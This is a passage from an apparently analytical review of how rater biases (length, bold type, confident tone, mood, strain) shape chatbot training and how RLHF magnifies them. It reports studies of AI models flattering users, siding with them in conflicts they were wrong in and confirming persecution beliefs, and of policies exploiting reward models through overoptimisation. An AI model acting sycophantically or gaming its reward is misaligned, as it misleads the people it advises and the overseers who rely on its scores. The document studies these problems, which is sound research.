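The experiment doesn't hold content completely fixed. A longer memo may contain more useful analysis, and rewriting it may change its quality in other ways. A control with memos rewritten at their original length would have shown how much of the fall came from rewriting alone. Even so, a fall of 27 points among experienced lawyers is hard to dismiss. In the original comparisons, the lawyers picked the better output about as often when the gap in length was smallest (64.0%) as when it was largest (65.7%), so they may have noticed which output was longer more than how much longer it was.

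*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) kept a language model's answers fixed and varied the explanations among three lengths. The 179 participants estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This experiment isolates the effect of presentation better than the lawyers' votes do, although it measured trust in an answer rather than preference between two.

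### Confident wording, citations and voice

In the same experiment, each of the model's explanations opened with language that expressed low, medium or high confidence. People trusted the same answer more when the language was more confident.

Trusting a confidently worded answer more isn't necessarily a mistake. A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers, and these give some indication of whether it is right. When Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording to those probabilities, people were better at judging whether the answers were correct. Confident wording is useful if the model sounds sure only when it is likely to be right. But if raters reward a confident tone and can't check the answer, training on their ratings could teach the model to sound sure even when it is likely to be wrong.

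Citations can mislead in a similar way. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) gave people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and some random. Citations significantly increased trust even when they were random. A random citation doesn't support an answer, so this is strong evidence that the appearance of authority increases trust by itself.

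Trust was lower when participants checked the citations. But participants chose whether to check, and those who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to do so, so checking itself may not have lowered their trust.

Voices and faces add cues that text lacks, such as tone and expression. Stewart and colleagues cite research in which politicians' non-verbal behaviour affected how debate viewers saw them. A chatbot's voice or avatar may well affect its ratings, but studies of politicians don't show by how much. *AudioJudge* (2025) tested AI models that judge speech. When two spoken answers had equal ratings, every model tended to prefer the longer one, but this result doesn't show how people respond to the voice itself.

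### Bold type, lists and emoji on leaderboards

Public chatbot leaderboards, or arenas, provide far more data on layout. A user types a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. The operators use the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the votes into a score for each model. In 2024 Chatbot Arena added style control, which estimates how the models would rank if their answers had the same style. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), the leaderboard has shown the style-controlled ranking by default since May 2025.

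Style control adds the difference in style between the two answers to the formula:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f\,\Delta_f\Big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $\beta$ is a model's score, $\Delta_f$ is how much more of feature $f$ answer A has than answer B, and $\gamma_f$ is how strongly that feature is associated with winning. The features are usually length and the amount of bold type, headers and lists. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) divides the difference in length by the combined length, so comparing an answer of 600 tokens (words or pieces of words) with one of 300 gives 0.33.

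Suppose model A's score is 0.1 higher than model B's, and A's extra bold type adds another 0.17. The formula gives A a 57% chance of winning. Style control sets the difference in style to zero, which lowers A's chance to 52%.

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, applied this method to about 137,000 votes on Compar:IA, a French government arena. The table shows how much the odds of winning rise when an answer has one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival. All the estimates allow for which models wrote the answers. (The last column uses about 127,000 votes and limits the influence of extreme answers.)

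| Feature | Alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold type | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |

These effects are modest. An 11% rise in the odds raises an even chance to about 53%, and the emoji effect raises it to less than 51%. Length adds 8.3% to the odds in the full model. The estimates for lists and headers shrink so much because these features usually appear together in long answers. The regression divides the effect between them, so each estimate depends on what else the researchers include.

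The estimated length effect also varies between sets of votes. *RSI Arena* estimated a coefficient of 0.169 in one stage of its voting and 0.394 in the next, compared with the 0.249 that Chatbot Arena published in 2024. The first two estimates are uncertain enough that the difference between them may be chance.

A harder problem is that models have their own layout habits. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) found that ChatGPT tended to put the key points of its lists in bold, while Claude used simpler lists. Voters who like ChatGPT for its content will therefore appear to like bold type. Including the models' scores in the analysis accounts for this when the habit is constant. On Compar:IA, including them reduced the full-model estimate for bold from 29.1% to 11.0%.

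The scores don't account for differences in quality between one model's answers. Suppose a model uses more bold type on questions it can answer well, because it has more key points to highlight. It will win more often on those questions, and the regression will attribute some of the wins to bold type even if no voter cares about it. Style control would then remove part of the model's real advantage.

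It can make a large difference to the rankings. When Zilinskas and colleagues checked the live Compar:IA leaderboard in July 2026, turning on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th. (In *VisionArena* (2024), where people vote on conversations about images, style control had a heavy effect on the captioning category.)

If style control mainly removed bias, the adjusted rankings should agree better with tests of ability that don't depend on votes. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with seven such tests, including mathematics, science and coding. Adjusting for formatting slightly lowered the correlation on all seven, but each difference was small enough to be due to chance. Each test covered only 10 to 38 models, and GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium 2508 were not among them, so the comparison can't show whether those two moved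 in the right direction.

### When form is part of quality

Those results are consistent with the view that good presentation is part of a good answer. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Schneider and colleagues (2018) of 103 studies with 12,201 participants, which found that headings, emphasis and visual pointers helped people remember and apply teaching material and made the work feel less demanding. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), readers tended to find scientific texts clearer after a language model had reworded them, though they preferred the original in a substantial share of cases.

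A preference for longer answers has a similar defence. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes a correction for reward models that favour long answers, but acknowledges that people may have good reason to prefer detail and sometimes ask for it. Yang and colleagues also point out that good legal work often covers exceptions and fine distinctions, which make it longer.

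Layout merits a higher rating when it helps people understand an answer or find a mistake in it, but the higher rating doesn't show that it helped. To find out, researchers can have people judge right and wrong answers, each in plain and formatted versions. *RM-Bench* tested reward models in a similar way.

Suppose people give plain answers an average of 70 points when they are right and 50 when they are wrong. If formatting raises the averages to 80 and 60, it hasn't helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. It has helped if it raises the average for right answers to 80 and lowers the average for wrong ones to 45. Steyvers and colleagues' finding on length resembles the first case, since people became more confident without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their finding on confident wording shows that it can have either effect, depending on whether it matches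 the model's chance of being right.

Formatting can help people use an answer as well as spot errors in it. A traveller may find the right platform sooner if a chatbot puts it in bold. Researchers could measure this benefit by asking people to complete a task using the answer and recording their speed and mistakes as well as their rating. If formatting raises the rating without changing speed or accuracy, it has made the answer more attractive but no more useful for that task.

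Formatting is easy to change without altering the content. *RM-Bench* used GPT-4o to strip it from detailed answers, and an arena could do the same for a random half of its comparisons. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend an experiment of this kind. It would show whether formatting itself gets an answer more votes, but showing whether it leaves voters better off would still require a task or a set of known errors.

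### Quick and considered ratings

First impressions might be more vulnerable to presentation than careful judgements, but the studies described here offer only indirect evidence. None of them compares how people judge the same plain and formatted answers at once with how they judge them after time to read and check them.

The arena votes offer some support. On Compar:IA, extra bold type was associated with 30.1% higher odds of winning when people voted after one question, but only 7.4% higher odds when they had asked at least two. People who continue a conversation have more to judge than its layout. But they chose to continue, so they may differ from other voters in their questions or aims. Someone who asks a single question may still read the answers closely. Unlike bold type, emoji had a slightly stronger association with winning in longer conversations.

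Yang and colleagues raise the possibility that lawyers saved time by favouring longer outputs. Their lawyers took a median of 1.9 minutes to compare two outputs, and 4.7 minutes to score one output against a detailed checklist. The quick comparisons matched the intended order of quality 66.9% of the time, against 54.2% for the checklist scores. However, always choosing the longer output would have matched that order 99.3% of the time, so the comparisons' higher match rate may reflect the lawyers' preference for length as well as their skill. The two methods also asked for different kinds of judgement, so the difference between them doesn't isolate the effect of time.

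Extra time doesn't guarantee a better judgement. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged whether claims were true, in most conditions with help from an AI system. The time they spent barely correlated with their accuracy (0.099). When they had only the system's explanation, the correlation was −0.539, so those who took longer tended to do worse. This may be because harder claims took longer.

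## Do mood, flattery and strain change what raters reward?

A rater's feelings can still affect the score when they read an answer slowly. Raters may arrive in a good or bad mood, an answer may please or annoy them, and the work may wear them down over weeks. A mood unrelated to the answers mostly adds noise, while a feeling caused by an answer creates a bias that the policy can exploit. Strain from the work could shift a whole team's scores in the same direction for months.

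### The mood a rater brings

Psychologists often explain the influence of mood with the feelings-as-information account. On this account, people evaluate something by asking themselves, usually without noticing, how they feel about it. They may then mistake a mood with some other cause for a reaction to the thing they are judging. The account predicts that the mood will lose its influence once they realise where it came from. Schwarz and Clore tested this prediction in two experiments published in 1983, which they look back on in *Mood as Information* (2003).

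In one experiment, students sat in a small, dark, soundproofed room and described a happy or sad event from their lives in detail. Schwarz and Clore had first told some of them that the room made people feel depressed, and some that it made people feel elated. Describing a sad event lowered students' satisfaction with their lives, but it had little effect on those who could blame the room for their low mood. These students had also recalled sad events, so the feeling seems to have mattered more than the memories.

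In the other experiment, an interviewer who claimed to be calling from out of town phoned students on sunny or rainy days and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. Feddersen, Metcalfe and Wooden (2016), in *Subjective wellbeing*, give the averages as 6.57 out of 10 on sunny days and 4.86 on rainy ones. The difference disappeared when the interviewer first asked, as an aside, how the weather was.

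The study had only 84 respondents, split into six groups by two kinds of weather and three ways of opening the call, or about 14 people per group if the groups were equal. *Rain & Happiness* (Simonsohn, 2015) puts the standard deviation of the answers at about 1.69 points, so the difference could plausibly be anywhere from roughly half a point to three points.

Much larger surveys have since found little or no effect of weather on life satisfaction. Simonsohn cites a study of a million Americans by Lucas and Lawless, which found none, even on days that were unusually sunny or cloudy for the season. He also cites Feddersen and colleagues' analysis of about 90,000 observations from Australian survey data, and describes the effect there as basically zero. But Feddersen and colleagues report that people were significantly more satisfied when there was more sunshine.

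Both descriptions can be right, because a survey of that size can detect a tiny effect. If researchers split 90,000 answers into two equal groups, with the standard deviation of 1.52 in the Australian data, a difference of 0.02 points would be statistically significant. That is about 1/85 of the difference in the 1983 study. Simonsohn adds that the 1983 difference was larger than the gap of about 1.5 points between people who had married in the past year and people who had lost a spouse.

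He considers whether the design of the later studies could explain their results. The 1983 interviewers chose days when the weather should have affected mood strongly, whereas the surveys covered ordinary days too. He finds such explanations unconvincing, but he doesn't conclude that the feelings-as-information account is wrong. Schwarz had pointed out to him that the 1983 study was about mistaking the source of a mood, and the surveys didn't measure mood at all. The surveys are strong evidence that the weather barely changes how people rate their lives, but they provide little evidence about how those ratings change when something does affect a person's mood.

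Other research on mood gives mixed results. In *The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements*, researchers put people into good or bad moods and found little or no effect on their answers about work, health and personality, and a repeat gave the same result. Questions about attitudes, such as job satisfaction, may have been an exception, but the researchers ran so many tests that this could be chance. By contrast, *Mood-congruent judgment is a general effect* reports three studies, with 202, 1,065 and 524 people, in which happier people judged pleasant things, such as good weather, more likely. Those studies relied on people's natural moods, so other differences between cheerful and gloomy people may explain the result.

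Even the direction of mood's effect on ratings can vary. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* describes an experiment in which people who had spent time in a pleasant room rated their lives more highly but their own housing less highly, presumably because it seemed worse by comparison. In another, people found funny film clips better after a clip that had put them in a bad mood. People might likewise rate a chatbot's answer more highly after an upsetting one.

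Annotators may be less vulnerable than the students were. Feddersen and colleagues found almost no effect of weather on nine more specific ratings, such as satisfaction with one's job or home, and the effect on life satisfaction shrank the more years people had answered the survey. Rating an answer for accuracy is also specific, and annotators do it many times. A vaguer question, such as "How good was this?", leaves more room for mood to affect the rating.

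How much a passing mood matters also depends on how developers collect and use the ratings. Averaging over many raters reduces the error from mood, but an agent with a single trainer gets no such reduction. Pairwise comparisons remove the error only if the mood raises both scores equally. If a cheerful rater enjoys a joke more but cares no more than usual about a correct date, the mood favours the funnier answer.

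### Answers that take the user's side

Reminding raters where a feeling came from probably helps less when it came from the answer itself. Raters who realise that sunshine cheered them up have a reason to ignore the feeling, but if a chatbot's praise cheered them up, they may count the feeling in the answer's favour even when they know its source.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) summarises a 2023 study in which Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in several commercial assistants. The team also analysed existing preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. This made human judgement a plausible source of the sycophancy, but these data can't show how sycophancy affects the person who receives it.

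Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested this directly in three experiments with 2,405 people. They first compared 11 language models with people and found that the models endorsed what users said they had done 49% more often. If people endorsed 40 actions out of 100, for example, the models would endorse about 60.

The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes test material that included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In every case, the community had decided that the poster had. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. One poster had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors were meant to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o praised the poster's intention to clean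 up and blamed the park.

In two of the experiments, participants read about an imaginary conflict and received either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic answer. In the other, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot over eight rounds. Participants who got the sycophantic version were more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. The Decoder reports that this willingness fell by up to 28%. In the 2025 preprint of the study, participants also rated the sycophantic answers higher in quality, trusted the model more and said they were more likely to use it again.

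The researchers assigned the answers at random, so sycophancy must have caused the higher ratings. Training a model on those ratings would have favoured the chatbot that left people less willing to make peace.

The evidence on behaviour is less complete, because the experiments measured what people said they were willing to do, not whether they later apologised. Comparing two chatbots also doesn't show by itself whether the sycophantic one made people more stubborn or the other one made them more conciliatory. In the preprint's exploratory analysis, the sycophantic answers were less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view, so part of the difference may come from what the non-sycophantic chatbot encouraged people to consider.

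People might rate a sycophantic answer highly because it makes them feel good, or because they already believe they were right, so an answer that agrees with them looks more accurate. Cinoo Lee, one of the study's authors, told reporters that making the delivery more neutral while keeping the content the same made no difference, according to ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated*. A warm tone therefore doesn't seem to be necessary. This fits the second explanation better, but it doesn't rule out the first, because people can enjoy hearing that they were right even in flat language. Asking participants about their mood after each answer would help to separate the two.

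Training would encourage sycophancy under either explanation, but who gives the ratings could matter. The Reddit community had no stake in the conflicts, and it had decided against the same people whom the models often supported. An annotator who rates advice to a stranger may be similarly detached, unlike a user who gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to advice about their own marriage.

### Approval at the time and regret later

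People in an experiment know that researchers are watching, and they may care less about the outcome than someone who has sought advice on their own. Anthropic's study of real conversations with its chatbot, Claude, therefore usefully complements the experiments. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations for signs that the exchange could weaken people's ability to judge and act for themselves, a risk they call disempowerment potential. In some conversations, Claude emphatically confirmed users' belief that others were persecuting them. In others, it passed definitive moral judgement on someone who wasn't there, or wrote complete personal messages that users appeared to send word for word.

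Severe disempowerment potential occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but it was much more common in personal areas such as relationships and became more frequent over time. Users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with greater disempowerment potential.

Sharma and colleagues say only that this may point to a tension between what users like in the short term and what is good for them in the long term. They are right to be cautious because they didn't assign the conversations at random. People who ask for help with a relationship may be more grateful for any answer than people who ask about a spreadsheet, and that alone could produce the link. But Cheng and colleagues found the same tendency when they did assign answers at random, so the two studies together make a stronger case than either alone.

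A user may approve of a message Claude wrote to their partner before the partner has read it. Researchers would have to ask users again later to learn whether they regret their approval, and the responses could change which kind of advice looks better. The table illustrates this with invented figures for 100 users per kind of advice.

| | Endorses the user | Questions the user |
|---|---|---|
| Approve at the time | 80 | 65 |
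| Approve, then regret following the advice | 24 | 3 |
| Approve and don't regret it | 56 | 62 |

The endorsing answer wins by 15 points on immediate approval but loses by 6 once regret counts. The real figures could change this result. If only 8 of the 80 users came to regret the endorsing answer, it would still win.

Measuring regret also misses some bad advice, because people regret advice only if they come to see it as a mistake. If a chatbot convinces a user that his neighbours are plotting against him, he may stay grateful for years. Low regret could therefore mean either that the advice was good or that it permanently changed the user's beliefs.

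### Strain from the work

Companies that train language models pay people to compare answers, often through outside contractors. Some of this work involves reading about violence, abuse or suicide. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesise that sustained distress leads these raters to favour answers that acknowledge feelings immediately, validate them without conditions, mirror the user's emotion and put off practical advice. They call this pattern "survival level emotional authenticity".

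The distress could come from disturbing prompts that raters see while comparing answers, or from strain carried over from labelling harmful content. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of either in preference raters. They rely on reports that content moderators and safety labellers have worked under heavy psychological strain, with high workloads and little support. Public sources rarely show whether these workers also compare chatbot answers.

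They make five predictions. The table lists them, along with other reasons why each might come true.

| Prediction | Another possible reason |
|---|---|
| The more distressing material raters have seen, the more they prefer unconditional validation | The mix of tasks changed over the same period |
| Models show the pattern most on prompts about trauma or loneliness and least on neutral questions | Distressed users need more comfort than people who want a fact |
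| Models whose raters worked under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts | Companies chose different personalities for their models |
| Affected models validate distressed users more and redirect them less towards help or coping strategies | Developers set out to make the models emotionally engaging |
| When a prompt falls between a safety refusal and emotional support, affected models engage supportively instead of giving a stock refusal | Developers wrote different safety instructions |

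Only the prediction about exposure concerns the raters themselves, and outsiders can't test it because the companies hold the data. The other four concern the finished models. For the balance between validation and redirection, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk count the sentences of each kind, $V$ and $R$, and calculate

$$\frac{V+1}{R+1}$$

An answer with five validating sentences and one sentence suggesting a helpline scores 3. A higher score would show that a model comforts people more, but not that strained raters were the cause.

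The paper compares its predictions with a simple alternative in which training makes a model about equally warm on every topic. That alternative is too easy to beat, because almost any thoughtful designer would want a chatbot to be gentler with a grieving person than with someone asking for a train time. A difference in warmth between topics is therefore weak evidence of strain.

The psychological argument also has a gap. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite the feelings-as-information account, whose best-known demonstration has held up poorly in large surveys. Even if the account is right, it predicts that unhappy raters will think less of everything they read, which wouldn't favour either answer in a pair. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use attachment theory, which holds that distressed people seek closeness and safety, to explain why strained raters would prefer the more validating answer. But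 the comfort in a chatbot's answer is meant for the user who wrote the prompt, not the rater. Some strained raters might want warmth on the user's behalf, while others might become numb or find effusive sympathy irritating.

An experiment could settle more than an audit of finished models. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest comparing raters under neutral and stressful conditions, but note that deliberately causing distress raises ethical problems. A company whose staff already do both safety labelling and answer comparisons could avoid some of these problems by randomly assigning raters to compare answers either before or after a labelling shift. If the more validating answer normally wins 50% of the time, the company would need about 1,600 independent comparisons in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 55%. In practice it would need more, because each rater would make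 many comparisons and these wouldn't be independent. This design would measure only the effect of a single shift, so studying strain that builds up over months would require a longer experiment.

Any such study would have to separate distress from fatigue, since the two can occur together. A tired rater may take shortcuts on any topic, such as choosing the longer answer, and fatigue should ease after a break. If distress is responsible, the change in ratings should increase with the amount of disturbing material a rater has seen and be clearest on emotional prompts. The researchers who tested continuous ratings of picture quality found no fatigue over 24 minutes, but the session was short and included nothing upsetting.

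If shared strain does change raters' preferences, developers could easily miss it. They often test a reward model on comparisons held out from its training data. If the same strained raters produced both sets, a reward model that has learned their bias will still score well.

### When comfort is what the user needs

A good answer should often provide comfort. Someone whose father has just died may want sympathy and no advice, and if they rate a comforting answer highly, the rating is correct. Treating every preference for warmth as bias would teach chatbots to be cold to people who have good reason to want kindness.

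The objection also applies to the hypothesis about strain. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk ask whose preferences should define the goal of training, and what state those people should be in. A calm rater isn't necessarily the better judge, because someone under strain may understand better than a rested colleague how a brisk list of coping strategies sounds to a person in despair. If the two raters disagree, researchers need outside evidence of who is right, such as how users fare afterwards or what experienced counsellors think of the answers.

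However, a chatbot can comfort users without endorsing what they did. It can say that a quarrel sounds painful and that their anger is understandable without adding that they were right to lie. In Cheng and colleagues' study, making the delivery neutral didn't reduce the harm, which suggests that the harm came from the verdict on the user's actions. A developer may therefore be able to make a chatbot less sycophantic without making it less kind.

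It is harder to predict whether users would reward such a chatbot. Researchers could test this by writing four answers to the same conflict, one warm and one neutral that side with the user, and one warm and one neutral that question what the user did. If the warm answer that questions the user scores nearly as well as the warm answer that sides with them, raters mainly want kindness, and training on their ratings could produce a chatbot that is both kind and honest. If it scores far lower, raters want to hear that they were right, and a policy that maximises their ratings will learn to say that.

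## How does a small bias in ratings grow during training?

Raters who only slightly prefer answers that validate the user can still change a chatbot's behaviour a lot, because training can magnify small preferences. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show this using a shift they suspect occurs in strained raters, but their arithmetic applies to any bias that pushes labels in one direction. Their inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them in real raters.

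### From labels to behaviour

Suppose raters normally choose a validating answer over a practical one half the time. If strain raises that share by $d$ in a fraction $f$ of the labels, the average share rises by $f \times d$. For example, if the share rises by 15 percentage points in 20% of the labels, the average rises by 3 points, from 50% to 53%.

The reward model then fits the new share. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the difference between two answers' rewards equals the natural logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the first one. The validating answer therefore gains

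$$\Delta r = \ln\frac{0.53}{0.47} - \ln\frac{0.50}{0.50} \approx 0.12$$

The last step trains the policy to maximize reward minus a KL penalty with coefficient β. The optimal policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. An extra reward of 0.12 therefore multiplies the odds of the validating answer by $e^{0.12/\beta}$, which is about 3.3 when β is 0.1 and 11 when β is 0.05. If the reference model gave only these two answers, equally often, the trained model would give the validating one 77% of the time when β is 0.1 and 92% when β is 0.05.

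| Shift in raters' choices | Added reward difference | Odds multiplied by (β = 0.1) | Odds multiplied by (β = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 51% | 0.04 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 50% to 53% | 0.12 | 3.3 | 11 |
| 50% to 63% | 0.53 | about 200 | about 42,000 |

The last row is about as large as the advantage that went with length when lawyers compared legal memos.

These values of β are not unusually low. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) puts the typical range at 0.01 to 0.1. It also shows that training magnifies any majority preference, whether or not it is a bias. If 80% of raters prefer one of two answers and β is 0.1, the ideal policy gives that answer 99.9999% of the time.

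A small bias therefore matters most when raters would otherwise be almost evenly split. If 80% of raters prefer an accurate answer and a bias cuts this to 77%, the ideal policy still favours the accurate answer by more than 100,000 to 1.

The formula describes perfect optimisation, which real training may not reach. However, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, observed a bias grow strongly in an actual language model. They signed chatbot answers with names that suggest a gender and a race, and simulated 60 annotators who favoured some names. An annotator with the average bias would pick the favoured kind of name in about 73% of otherwise equal pairs. They then trained a model directly on the choices, without a separate reward model. The model started out evenly balanced and ended up giving the favoured kind of name a probability of 96%. They also found that training made answers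 longer when real annotators favoured length.

Slider ratings involve no logarithm, because regression fits the average rating directly. If 20% of ratings on a scale from −1 to 1 rise by 0.15, the predicted rating rises by 0.03, and with β at 0.1 the odds grow by a factor of 1.35. Stretching the scale to −10 to 10 without changing β would raise the factor to 20. The growth depends on the size of the bias relative to β, so a developer who changes the rating scale may also need to change β.

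### Why more labels don't remove a shared bias

Collecting more labels reduces random error but not bias. If $N$ independent raters compare the same two answers and each is equally likely to choose either, the share who choose the first will typically differ from 50% by $0.5/\sqrt{N}$. That is 5 percentage points with 100 labels and half a point with 10,000. If the raters share a bias that shifts the result by 3 points, the shift is hard to distinguish from chance with 100 labels but clear with 10,000, so the reward model can learn the bias more precisely from the larger set.

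Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tested how well training copes with random error. They used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. The best quality they could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which rises by only 40% over that range. The pattern held even when random noise changed a third of the labels. But that noise was independent from one label to the next, so the result doesn't show that training copes with a bias that raters share.

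Raters who work for the same contractor, under the same instructions, may also make similar errors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard formula from survey statistics to estimate how many independent raters such a workforce is worth:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of raters in each group and $\rho$ is the correlation between members of the same group. With five groups of 200 raters and a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 raters give an average only as precise as about 48 independent raters would. The typical error in the average share is 7.2 percentage points, compared with 1.6 if all 1,000 raters were independent.

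Correlation doesn't change the expected shift of 3 points. It adds a further error, because a few groups may happen to lean the same way, and it makes the shift harder to detect. Hiring more people into the same five groups would hardly help, since the workforce could never be worth more than 50 independent raters. Adding new groups would reduce the chance error, but not a bias that every group shares. (Nobody has measured this correlation among people who compare chatbot answers.)

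Ferrara and colleagues prove that votes can reveal how annotators' biases differ, but not the bias they share. If every annotator overrates long answers by the same amount, the votes look exactly as they would if long answers were better by that amount. Developers can't distinguish these two cases by studying the votes more closely, so they need other evidence.

### Choosing the best of 16

A biased reward doesn't necessarily make answers worse. A simple way to see this is best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes $n$ answers and the software returns the one with the highest score. Let each answer's score be

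$$\text{score} = q + b\,s$$

where $q$ is its quality, $s$ is its presentation and $b$ is how much presentation affects the score. Suppose quality and presentation are independent and normally distributed, quality has a standard deviation of 1, and $b\,s$ has a standard deviation of 0.5.

The variances add up to 1.25, so the score has a standard deviation of about 1.12. The best of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so selecting it raises the score by an average of 1.97. Quality accounts for 80% of the variance, so it also accounts for 80% of the increase, or 1.58. The remaining 0.39 comes from presentation, which improves by 0.79 of its own standard deviation.

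Choosing by quality alone would have raised quality by 1.77. The bias therefore removes about a tenth of that improvement, and the score makes the progress look larger than it is, but the answers still get much better.

If quality and presentation are correlated, the average gain in quality is

$$1.77 \times \frac{\sigma_q^2 + \text{corr}(q,s)\,b\,\sigma_q\,\sigma_s}{\text{standard deviation of the score}}$$

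where $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_s$ are the standard deviations of quality and presentation. The gain is negative, meaning that quality falls, only when

$$\text{corr}(q,s)\; b\,\sigma_s < -\sigma_q$$

Quality can therefore fall only if better presentation goes with lower quality and presentation varies the score more than quality does. In the example, $b\,\sigma_s$ is 0.5, so no correlation could make quality fall. If $b\,\sigma_s$ were 2 and the correlation −0.6, choosing the highest-scoring of 16 responses would lower quality by about 0.22 standard deviations.

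Length probably doesn't meet this condition in ordinary use, because longer answers tend to be more thorough. Agreement with the user is more likely to meet it, since an answer cannot both endorse a false belief and correct it.

### Why quality can rise and then fall

In the normal model, quality either rises or falls steadily as $n$ grows. Experiments have found a different pattern, known as overoptimisation, in which quality rises and then falls while the reward keeps rising. The classic study is Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human labels are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, instead of people, to label 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of these comparisons, then optimised answers against the proxies using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n with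 up to 60,000 answers per prompt.

For best-of-n, a simple curve fitted the gold score:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - c\,d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and $a$ and $c$ depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at $d = a/(2c)$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Larger proxies and more data gave better results. In reinforcement learning, the KL penalty worked like stopping early, since it did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance from the start.

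Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, the proxy may learn to score longer answers higher at any length. Optimisation then produces answers so long that extra length no longer improves them.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how this can happen with just three possible answers. A model gives a good answer (quality 0.9) 49% of the time, a mediocre one (0.6) 49% of the time, and a bad one (0.4) that is very appealing for irrelevant reasons 2% of the time. Their rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the bad answer narrowly scores highest. Across the model's ordinary answers, reward and quality still correlate at about 0.88, so an ordinary test would make the reward look reliable. The table shows what happens as the software chooses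 from more answers.

| Answers to choose from | Chance of choosing the bad one | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.84 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.76 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.47 |

Choosing from a few answers mostly replaces mediocre ones with good ones. With a hundred to choose from, the bad answer is usually among them, and it gets chosen whenever it appears. The normal model can't produce this reversal because, in that model, quality rises with the score at the same rate even among the highest scores.

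The frequency of extreme errors in the reward can also matter. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that quality can keep improving as the KL penalty weakens if errors in the reward are independent of quality and extreme errors are rare enough. If extreme errors are more common, a policy can stay very close to the reference policy and earn an enormous reward while its answers are no better than before training. Extreme errors seemed to be rare enough in the reward models they tested, but they doubt that the errors are independent of quality.

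*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the rise and fall as inevitable for best-of-n and a broad class of similar methods, but some imperfect rewards don't produce it. The independent presentation bias above never causes a decline, and neither does adding a constant to a perfect reward, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out. The pattern does occur outside Gao and colleagues' artificial set-up. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found overoptimisation in methods that train the policy on pairs without a separate reward model.

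In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold model defines the right answer, so the curves measure how badly the proxy copies the gold model's labels. The researchers acknowledge that the curves leave out the raters' own biases. If people prefer flattery, a gold model trained on their choices will score flattery highly, and the scores it gives may keep rising while the advice gets worse.

### The covariance condition for sycophancy

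Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when optimisation makes a model more likely to endorse a user's false belief. Let $A$ be 1 if an answer endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't. For the ideal policy under a KL penalty, the share of answers that endorse it changes by

$$\frac{\text{Cov}\left(A,\; e^{r/\beta}\right)}{E\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]}$$

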